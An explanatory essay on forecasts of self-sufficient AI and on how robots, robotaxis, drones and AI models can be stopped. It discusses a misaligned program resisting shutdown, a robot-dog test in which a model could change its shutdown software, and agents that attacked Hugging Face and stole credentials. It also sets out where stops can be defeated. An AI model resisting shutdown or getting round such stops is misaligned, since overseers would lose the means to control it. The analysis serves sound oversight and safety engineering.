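An AI system that had escaped from its sandbox would still depend on human workers. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long this dependence will last. In their conversation in Asterisk, Cotra says that self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and copy itself without human labour, is more likely than not within ten years. In Planned Obsolescence, she says it might exist within five years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

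Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly earlier robots have spread. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown a lot since, but they are still far from everywhere. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person and the point when there are 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work at the same time, helped by large increases in AI's general intelligence.

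Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what robots can do, how long they last, how many there will be and how much work they will leave to people.

### Bodies or control

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the software that controls them is poor. Lee attributes more of the problem to their hands, energy use and reliability. The disagreement affects how soon robots could become more useful, because a company can send better software to every robot it has sold, but it has to manufacture better hands.

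Letting a person control the robot is one way to separate the two explanations. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set 18 tasks for three kinds of two-armed robot, including hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and packing a backpack. The best of ten robot-control models succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, while experienced people operating the same robots remotely succeeded every time. On a separate set of 42 simulated tasks, the best of 30 models averaged 8.8% and people averaged 76%.

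The models did worst when they faced something new. On simulated tasks that varied the lighting, clutter and objects, no model succeeded more than 9.3% of the time, compared with 88% for people. On tasks with open-ended instructions, the best model succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

These results favour Cotra's explanation, since the same arms did far better with a person in control. But the models learned from recordings of people doing the tasks remotely, so the benchmark could include only tasks the arms could do. It can't show how much of a technician's job the arms are unable to do.

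### Touch and fingers

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more training of the usual kind will not be enough to make robots skilled with their hands. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope that robots will learn this skill from videos of people, but a video does not show how hard a hand is squeezing. Brooks says AI learned to handle speech, images and text only after engineers had found ways to record each of them that kept what people need to understand it. Nobody has an equivalent way to record and replay touch.

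A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. She still succeeded, and a quarter of human speed would often be fast enough for a system maintaining its own servers. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which many robots can't.

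Brooks also says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment, but results from Google DeepMind, which has no such interest, are consistent with his point about fingers. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, DeepMind's robot model succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but only 40% of the time at a task involving a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. The tasks differ, so the success rates are not directly comparable. DeepMind describes handling objects with several fingers as still challenging.

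Lee suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs. A data centre built for two-fingered grippers would take much less dexterity to maintain than one built for human technicians.

### General-purpose models with robot arms

Robot control improved quickly in the autumn of 2026, and much of the improvement came from models that were not built for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, briefly topped the RoboDojo rankings, ahead of specialised robot models, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Earlier general-purpose models mostly gave high-level instructions to other robot software, whereas Astra can specify the positions the gripper should move to.

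Its success depended heavily on the task. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its Claude models, which completed at most 5.5% of full manipulation tasks when they controlled the robot's movements at a low level. They did better when they could call on software already trained to move a robot.

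The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in this test.

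The robot had no sense of touch, so the results show that vision and reasoning can accomplish more than many people expected. But they don't refute Brooks, who quotes a colleague's view that folding towels and T-shirts requires little force or touch. Plugging in a stiff connector behind a server may require much more.

GPT-6.2 Astra also took about ten seconds to plan each set of movements, which is fast enough for moving a box but too slow for catching one that slips. Speed may improve quickly, since the previous version took 15 seconds. The model is too large to run on a robot's own hardware, so the robot would need a network connection or a smaller model of its own.

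A success rate of 41% is far too low for unattended maintenance. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a ten-step repair only 35% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes the repair 90% of the time. A robot can often retry a failed step, but not if the failure broke the part.

### Working without help

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed how well robots performed 14 practical tasks. Robots that mainly move around were already in commercial use, as were warehouse robots that pick up varied items with over 99% reliability. Robots did few other tasks that involve handling objects outside the laboratory. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop computer, and assembling furniture was far from solved.

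The longest unaided run cited is a demonstration by DYNA Robotics, in which the company's own robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. That is about five failures, which a laundry can tolerate, but a data centre might not tolerate five badly fitted cooling pipes.

People still intervene when robots do less uniform work. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices for over six months, but says that many unusual situations required a person to take remote control. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, requests human help on the rare occasions it can't handle an item. Companies seldom publish how many times per hour a remote operator intervenes, although that rate would be a better measure of self-sufficiency than a video of a successful task.

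Batteries last about two hours in the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 hours in wheeled ones. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Neither limit is decisive, because a robot can recharge itself and work at night.

Breakdowns could be more serious. Suppose a robot works for 140 hours before it breaks, and repairing it takes 20 hours of work by other robots, including making the spare parts. The fleet would spend one seventh of its working time on repairs. If each repair took 140 hours, the fleet would do nothing but repair itself. A robot that breaks every week could therefore still be useful, but only if other robots could fix it quickly. Rivière and Denain reviewed no test in which robots repaired one another.

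### The work left for people

Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain that keeps AI running, from mines to data centres, and count the jobs that people still do. Without such a map, nobody can say how close the chain is to running without people.

Some parts are already highly automated. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving mining trucks, which run almost continuously with little human oversight. Many solar farms and small hydroelectric plants have nobody on site most of the time, though crews still visit to repair them. Lee suspects that chip factories have automated most of their routine tasks and keep staff largely to fix machines. Meta is still testing its repair robots for data centres. In each case, much of the work left for people is irregular repair, which robots do badly.

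Lee expects this division of labour to last because it is often the cheapest. A simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job if a person brings it a box of parts. A humanoid that could also fetch the box would cost more and break more often. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of each job, hire people for the rest and expand production.

That expansion could keep the number of workers high. If machines take over 99% of the work in a factory that employs 1,000 people, ten people are enough to maintain the same output. But if output then grows a hundredfold, the factory needs 1,000 people again. An AI system would depend less on people only if it could manage with the smaller output.

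Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks at about the same time. She compares this to intellectual work, where engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models then learned programming, conversation and essay writing together. The comparison is reasonable, and GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement across very different tasks gives it some support. But language models could learn from text that people had already written, and there is no comparable store of recorded repairs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on the most valuable physical jobs, including the unwritten skills of chip workers, because they would profit from it.

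### How long it would take to build 100 million robots

Humanoid robots are now in mass production. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted 16,000 installed worldwide in 2025, and told Daily Maverick that the robots in 2024 had been mostly prototypes. Omdia's count for 2025 was just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) reported more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and expected over 50,000 for the whole year. Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter as over 16,000, which suggests that the forecast was about right.

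Cotra asked Lee whether, if everybody agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, they should simply extend the trend. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years, the total built is

10,000 × (2^*n* − 1).

The total is about 82 million robots after 13 years and 164 million after 14, so it passes 100 million in the fourteenth year. If each robot lasts only one year, the number in working order is that year's production, which reaches 100 million in the fifteenth year. A short working life therefore delays the result by only one year while production is doubling, because about half of all the robots ever made were made in the past year.

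With Counterpoint's forecast of 50,000 robots in 2026 as the starting point, the dates are:

| Yearly growth in production | Total built passes 100 million | 100 million working, if each lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 2033 | 2033 |
| Doubles | 2036 | 2037 |
| Grows by 70% | 2039 | 2041 |
| Grows by 50% | 2043 | 2045 |

Robot production roughly tripled in 2026, but forecasters expect growth to slow. An estimate reported by TechNode (2026) projects that shipments will rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or about 70% a year, and IDC (2026) also forecasts just over 500,000 by 2030. The growth rate matters much more than the number of robots needed. If production doubled every year, needing a billion robots instead of 100 million would delay the date when there were enough by only four years, from 2036 to 2040.

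Every date in the table falls within twenty years, so a shortage of robots can't justify Lee's forecast of under 10% in that time unless growth averages less than about 40% a year. Otherwise, his forecast has to depend on the robots not being good enough, or on people remaining necessary for some of the work.

One year of rapid growth is also weak evidence for ten more. Yearly doubling would mean making and selling 51 million robots in 2036, more than half the number of vehicles the world now makes in a year. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while manufacturing took 13%. TechNode's source puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts robots hired out for shows as commercial. If Counterpoint's breakdown is right, most buyers don't yet depend on the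 robots to do useful work, and demand could level off well before 100 million.

Durability also matters more once growth stops. If factories settle at 100 million robots a year and each robot lasts ten years, the fleet eventually reaches a billion. If each lasts one year, the fleet stays at 100 million, and the factories have to replace all of it every year. In Lee's example, a robot with a weak elbow motor lasts one week. Keeping 100 million of those running without repairs would take 5.2 billion new robots a year.

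### New technology that needs few robots

Cotra's forecast also includes a route that would avoid most of this manufacturing. Very capable AI systems in a data centre might direct people and a few robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

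Such machines could multiply quickly. Growing from one gram to one tonne takes about 20 doublings. At one doubling every three hours, with enough raw material, that would take two and a half days. Robot production that doubles every year would need 20 years for the same growth.

Bacteria show that self-copying machinery of this size is possible, but they don't maintain power stations or run AI models. The new machines would have to do those jobs or make them unnecessary, and nobody has designed one that could do either.

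Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find a way to keep itself running without people, though it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. A cut finger also heals, while a steel one has to be replaced. These are reasons to expect conventional robots to fall short, but also reasons why biological technology would be useful to an AI system.

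It is hard to put an upper limit on the probability of this route because it relies on technology that doesn't exist. Forecasters can count robots and extend the trend, but they have no such data for this technology. The probability depends mostly on how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best scientists could invent new technology, and on how many slow experiments they would need. Cotra doubts that anyone can justify a very low probability, and Lee disagrees.

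The uncertainty limits how confident anyone can be about the overall date. Suppose someone gives the robot route a 3% chance of succeeding within twenty years and the biological route a 15% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97 × 0.85, or about 18%. A forecaster who stays below 10% overall, as Lee does, has to be confident that both routes will fail.

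### Signs that both would accept

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years: how many humanoid robots are made, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robot control stopped improving.

Developments in robot production and control during 2026 favored Cotra's view. Lee could reasonably answer that sales of robots for shows are not the kind of growth he meant. Factories and warehouses buying second and third batches after using the first for a year would be stronger evidence, because those buyers would know how much repairs cost.

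Cotra also wants to track the quality of robot hands. She asks whether anyone could build a really good one for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is mainly cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, Brooks's objection would be much stronger.

Lee and Cotra would disagree about what it meant if specialised machines improved quickly but companies made few humanoids. Lee would conclude that people were still essential, whereas Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress, whatever the machines looked like. The number of people the chain still needs would help settle this, because it directly measures how much the chain depends on them.

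Companies could begin to measure how long machines can keep a system running without people by keeping staff out of a data centre, a power station and part of a chip factory, and recording how long each ran before somebody had to go in. The test would also have to exclude remote operators, since steering a robot is human labour. Each site would need to use only spare parts that machines had made and delivered, or the test would leave out the work of people elsewhere in the supply chain.

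## How robots, vehicles and drones are stopped

Robots that could keep a data centre running would be powerful machines, and engineers have spent decades learning to stop such machines safely. They designed their methods to deal with broken parts and workers who step into a machine's path, not a control program that acts to keep the machine running. Some of these methods would still work against such a program, as long as people can reach the machine and it is safe once it stops.

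### Cutting the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes them for the company's customers.

| Category | What happens | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | A conveyor belt that soon coasts to a halt |
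| 1 | The machine stops under control, then its actuators lose power | A heavy saw blade that would otherwise go on spinning |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and its actuators keep their power | An arm holding a part still between two tasks |

Category 1 exists because cutting the power isn't always the quickest way to stop a machine. A powered motor can brake a saw blade in a fraction of the time the blade would take to coast to a stop.

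The main international and American standards allow only Categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, according to *Stop Categories*, a guide for machine builders, although one Canadian standard also permits Category 2. A machine in a Category 2 stop still has power, so a fault or a new command could move it again. If its control program is misaligned, the machine stays still only as long as the program follows the stop command.

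A Category 1 stop has a smaller version of the same problem, because the motors still have power while the machine slows down. Designers can limit this with a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, one second, whether or not the machine has stopped.

### A stop outside the control program

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to override every other function in every operating mode. Just resetting the button must not restart the machine.

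In a typical design, the red emergency stop button holds two pairs of electrical contacts closed, each in its own circuit. A safety relay lets the motors run only while current flows through both circuits, so a cut wire also stops the machine. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, and the relay then either disconnects the motors or blocks the signals that a motor drive needs to produce turning force. Engineers call the second method safe torque off, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), an edition of IEC 60204-1, revised the requirements for it.

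The ordinary control program has no part in this sequence, and no command it can send would restore the current. This protects workers from a program that has frozen or contains a bug, and it would protect them equally well from one pursuing the wrong goal. In Palisade's robot dog test, by contrast, the shutdown button worked through software that the model could change.

A misaligned program could still drive the machine out of reach, block the way to the stop button or do its damage before anyone pressed it. It might also attack the safety system, which in many modern machines is a small computer. Standards allow the use of a computer for this if it is reliable enough, but reliability doesn't protect it from intruders. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key to prevent changes to their programs, but somebody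 had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered only because it triggered a fault that made the controllers shut the plant down.

A capable AI system may not make the attackers' mistake. A wired circuit, or a safety computer that nobody can reprogram without turning a key on site, protects much better than a safety computer that accepts updates over the plant's network.

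### How much room a stop needs

Even a perfect emergency stop takes time. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second. A sensor notices the person, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily for 0.5 seconds. The gap between them closes by:

- 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 metres, because the person keeps walking
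- 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres, before the robot starts to brake
- ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 metres, while it brakes

The total is about 1.3 metres. Designers then add allowances for an outstretched arm and for errors in the sensor's measurements.

With a radio link, the person and the machine get closer before the machine stops. Many wireless stops send a regular signal that permits the machine to run, and the machine halts if the signal disappears. If the signal comes ten times a second and the machine waits for three missed signals before reacting, the delay is 0.3 seconds and the two move another 0.8 metres closer. A shorter wait would be safer for the person but would also stop the machine whenever the radio link briefly failed.

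The calculation also assumes that the robot keeps to its speed limit. With the same brakes, a robot moving at 3 metres per second needs 1.5 seconds to stop, and its stopping distance rises from 1.3 to about 5.1 metres. If the ordinary program could raise the speed, the stop button would still work, but the robot would stop too late. The speed limit must therefore be as independent of that program as the button is. For example, a safety circuit could measure the speed itself and cut the power when the robot moves too fast.

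### Robots that fall over

A robot arm bolted to the floor usually has brakes that clamp its joints when the power goes off, and a four-wheeled robot stays where it is. A humanoid robot can fall when it loses power, because it stays upright only while its controller keeps adjusting its joints.

If a humanoid robot loses power, its knees and hips fold. An adult-sized robot's centre of mass is roughly 0.9 metres above the floor, and an object falls that far in 0.43 seconds, so the robot could be on the floor in about a second. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, about as much as a 20-kilogram sack dropped from two metres. Brakes that locked the joints would not solve the problem, because a robot stopped in mid-step topples over.

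A gentler option is a Category 1 stop in which the robot kneels or sits before it loses power. But kneeling requires balance, which depends on control software that may be what has gone wrong. A designer could give the job to a separate controller with its own sensors, one fixed kneeling routine and a timer that cuts the power at the end. The main program would then have no control over the stop. People would need to stay further away, though. If kneeling takes two seconds and the speeds are the same as before, the gap between robot and person closes by about 4.5 metres. A robot 1.7 metres tall could still fall towards the person, so the separation needed is about 6.2 metres.

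Existing standards cover little of this. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, clarified the requirements for safety functions and added some on cybersecurity. But BSI, the British standards body, notes in a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around.

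A new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage when national bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a parts maker in the working group, says work began in July 2025 and is planned to take three years. The standard will cover only workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home.

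The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from January 2027. It requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, but these two requirements conflict for a humanoid. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* gives January 2026 as the start of work on the European version of the new standard. If the working group keeps to its timeline, manufacturers will have to interpret the law for about eighteen months before the standard is available.

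The regulation also changes what must happen when a machine loses contact. The directive it replaces required wirelessly controlled machines to stop automatically when they no longer received the correct signals. The regulation requires only that a failed connection must not lead to a dangerous situation. This suits machines that are dangerous to stop, but it means that cutting the link will no longer reliably halt a machine that meets the rules.

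### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis give the best evidence of what happens when many machines need attention at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out the traffic lights. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had 800 to 1,000 cars in the city at the time, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

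Waymo's cars drive themselves with on-board computers but can ask remote staff for advice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of one blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at the same time that the staff fell behind and cars waited in traffic for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. This may have cut some cars off from remote help.

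Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes and ask for help at one in ten. That makes 18 requests a minute. If each takes half a minute to answer, nine people can keep up, and twelve can do so comfortably. If the cars instead ask at one junction in five, 36 requests arrive each minute and the twelve people can answer only 24. After half an hour, 360 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. The real queue would grow more slowly because a stopped car makes no new requests, but a modest increase in the cars' caution can still leave an adequate staff unable to keep up.

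Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times during San Francisco's December power outage, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a public hearing on the blackout, says more than 1,500 cars stopped, but the fleet was not that large, which means many cars must have stopped more than once. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

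Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the fleet to pull over and park, so that it could bring the cars back to their depots in waves. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, which is 6–8% of the fleet if each case was a different car. A command can reach every connected car in seconds, but each stranded car may need its own person to retrieve it. The cars also blocked one another. Some might have to move before others can, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately, according to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

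Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and request help when they can't determine what to do. This is sensible for one car, but it isn't safe when hundreds do it in a city full of fire engines. The order to park came only after many cars had already stopped in the road.

The blackout was an easy test of whether a company can halt its fleet, because none of the cars resisted. Waymo halted its fleet, with some stragglers. If the on-board software had ignored the order, people would have had to go to every car, as they did to retrieve the 63, and stop it while it was moving.

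### A hundred cars that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan failed and stopped in the middle of roads, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Some were on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) reports no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis.

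The police blamed a "system failure" while the cause was still under investigation. Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a problem with the connection to Baidu's servers, or a flaw in the cars' software, had triggered an automatic "safe stop". If the connection was the cause, the fleet was easy to halt, because cutting one link would have stopped a hundred cars at once. But the stop endangered passengers and other drivers. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide.

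Every fleet's designer has to choose whether a car stops or carries on when it loses contact. If a separate circuit makes it stop, the car will halt even if its software is misaligned, but it may halt on a bridge. A car that carries on can find somewhere better to stop, but people have to trust its software to do so. A compromise would be to let the car drive for perhaps two minutes after losing contact and then cut its power. At 50 kilometres per hour, it could travel about 1.7 kilometres in that time, enough to leave most bridges.

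### Stopping cars by order

Other halts in 2026 were less sudden. Over the 4 July holiday, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A flat battery is certain to stop a machine, but people can't choose where it stops. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with another storm on the way, the company paused service in advance, at 4 a.m., early enough that the cars could be parked before any trouble started.

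A Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were blocking traffic on Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Police normally stop a driver with signals that the driver understands and obeys. In a driverless car, the control program has to recognize and follow those signals, so this kind of stop depends on the program, whereas an emergency button works independently of it.

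Stopping the company was easier. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all five US areas where it had offered rides on them.

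California had already tightened its rules in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists duties the state is phasing in. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. They must also give emergency crews access to a manual override.

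The first two duties would have helped in the blackout, but both rely on a working link and on cars that follow commands. The manual override doesn't need the link, but whether it would work against misaligned software depends on the manufacturer's design. A lever that disconnects the computer from the steering and brakes would work, while a button that signals the computer to hand over control might not.

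### Drones that no longer need the link

Most civilian drones that lose their radio link return to their takeoff point, land, or hover until the battery runs low and then land, depending on their settings. Even hovering drains the battery, so a small quadcopter usually has to come down within about half an hour whatever its software does.

Procedures for a lost control link can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy robot helicopter, the Fire Scout, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have followed a programmed route back to base, but it flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control through another ground station. The Navy blamed a software fault.

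Military designers increasingly want drones to keep going when they lose their radio link. In Ukraine both sides jam radio links so heavily that many remotely piloted attack drones never reach their targets. With some newer drones, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and an on-board computer then follows it with the camera and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres without a link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10–20% for drones under manual control and 70–80% for those with autonomous navigation. Other drones trail a long optical fibre, which jamming can't affect, but their pilots keep control as long as the fibre is intact.

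A drone that halts when it loses contact is useless to an army whose enemy can jam it. Armies therefore have a strong incentive to remove the one feature that would let people stop a drone from a distance, whereas makers of factory robots and driverless taxis usually gain from a dependable stop. A recall order can't reach a drone that has lost its link, so people would have to shoot it down, catch it in a net or wait for its power to run out, which can take hours for a long-range attack drone with a petrol engine.

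A drone's on-board program for tracking a tank by camera is narrow and cannot plan an escape. The greater danger is a misaligned system higher in the chain of command that picks the targets or launches the drones, because nobody could reverse its decisions once the drones were out of radio range. A physical launch control that only people can operate would be a better safeguard than a recall signal.

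### Flaws that hand over control

Someone who takes over a robot's software can often disable any stop functions that depend on it. In 2017 the security firm IOActive reported nearly 50 flaws in home, business and industrial robots from several makers. It later showed that some of these flaws let an attacker change the safety settings of an industrial arm. The firm complained that several makers were slow to fix the flaws.

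Newer robots have had similar problems. In 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported a remote-access service in a robot dog made by Unitree, a Chinese company that is among the largest makers of walking robots. Unitree shut the service down. That September they described a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids. The flaw could give someone nearby full control of a robot, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others within range. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out as updates.

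The ability to spread between robots at close range matters most, because disconnecting the robots from the internet would not stop the spread. An update protects only the robots that install it, and a compromised robot may block it. A wired emergency stop would still halt any robot that a person could reach.

### Which machines people can halt

| Machine | On losing contact | Is it safe to halt on the spot? | Can people halt it if its software is misaligned? |
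|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | Often continues its programmed task | Usually, if brakes hold the load | Yes, with a wired stop or the building's power switch |
| Stable wheeled robot | Stops or continues, depending on the design | Usually, away from roads and exits | Yes, if they can reach it or a separate circuit enforces a wireless stop |
| Balancing humanoid | Depends on the design | No, it falls | Yes, but perhaps only by letting it fall |
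| Robotaxi | Continues, parks or stops in its lane | Often not | One at a time, unless a separate circuit can cut its power |
| Civilian drone | Returns, lands or hovers | No | Not dependably from a distance, but the battery soon ends the flight |
| Attack drone with on-board guidance | Continues to its target | Depends on what is below it | Rarely after launch |

Manufacturers already calculate how reliable a stop is. Industrial robots commonly have safety functions rated at "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. One robot running around the clock would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but a fleet of 10,000 would take only 100 hours. The fleet could therefore have about one dangerous failure every 100 hours and still meet the limit. The rating covers faults in parts and design, but it doesn't cover a program that is trying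 to defeat the stop.

To test whether a robot's emergency stop is independent of its ordinary computer, engineers could replace the robot's usual program with one that demands full speed and ignores every order, then press the stop button and measure how far the robot travels. A second team could have full control of the ordinary computer for a week and try to disable the stop without touching the hardware. If the team succeeded even once, the stop would not be independent. Humanoid robots should go through the same tests mid-step, on stairs and while carrying something heavy.

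Fleets need large-scale tests, because the San Francisco backlog would never have appeared with ten cars. A company could cut the links of several hundred cars without warning on a quiet night and count how many ended up in a traffic lane. It could then repeat the test with a tenth of its usual remote staff. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake, and such a drill would supply some of that proof. Anyone judging the drill would need to know how many remote operators the company had for each car, which Waymo declined to reveal at the hearing on the blackout.

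California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to deploy fully driverless cars to report every case in the previous twelve months in which one of its cars became immobilised. These reports will give the state better figures on how often cars stop unintentionally. To find out whether cars stop when someone tries to halt them, the state would also have to ask for the results of deliberate halts.

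## Off switches in chips, data centres and law

Most AI models run in data centres, where the owner can cut the power, disconnect the network or withdraw a model's access to other systems. More ambitious proposals call for an off switch in every AI chip or a law requiring companies to maintain one.

### Power and network

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended mainly for fires, that stops all the machines at once by disconnecting them from both the grid and the backup batteries. Pressing it also shuts down the machines of every other customer in the room and erases working memory that investigators might need.

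Cutting the network connection is less disruptive than cutting the power. The model keeps running but can't reach anything outside, and staff can reconnect it in seconds if the alarm was false. However, agents could still damage machines inside the building. Both the network and power switches also have to be out of the agents' reach, which a circuit breaker usually is but a program that turns servers off remotely may not be.

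Scribner (2026) points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that a powerful model runs on many computers, so it cannot be stopped by pulling a single plug. A company would normally stop it by refusing everyone's requests. Anthropic did this on Friday 12 June 2026, after a US government order barred foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it did so late that evening. Anthropic therefore took less than seven hours to withdraw a product that, by its own account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

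This is good evidence that a company can quickly cut off its own customers. But the models did nothing to stay in service, and nobody was looking for escaped copies. Ending customers' access also doesn't show that every copy inside the company has stopped.

If a data centre's owner refused to act, a government could use force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage rivals' most threatening AI projects through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They recommend building these data centres far from cities. An attack could start a war, and the attacker has to know where the system is running.

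### Revoking an agent's credentials

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to use a company's email, files or bank account. Revoking them stops the agent from using those services without shutting down the model for everyone else. Scribner describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it.

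That can be true only of credentials the product controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also created administrator accounts and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys, so revoking the credentials OpenAI had given them would not have been enough. Keys that expire after a few minutes would limit the damage from theft, unless the agents could also reach the service that issues new ones.

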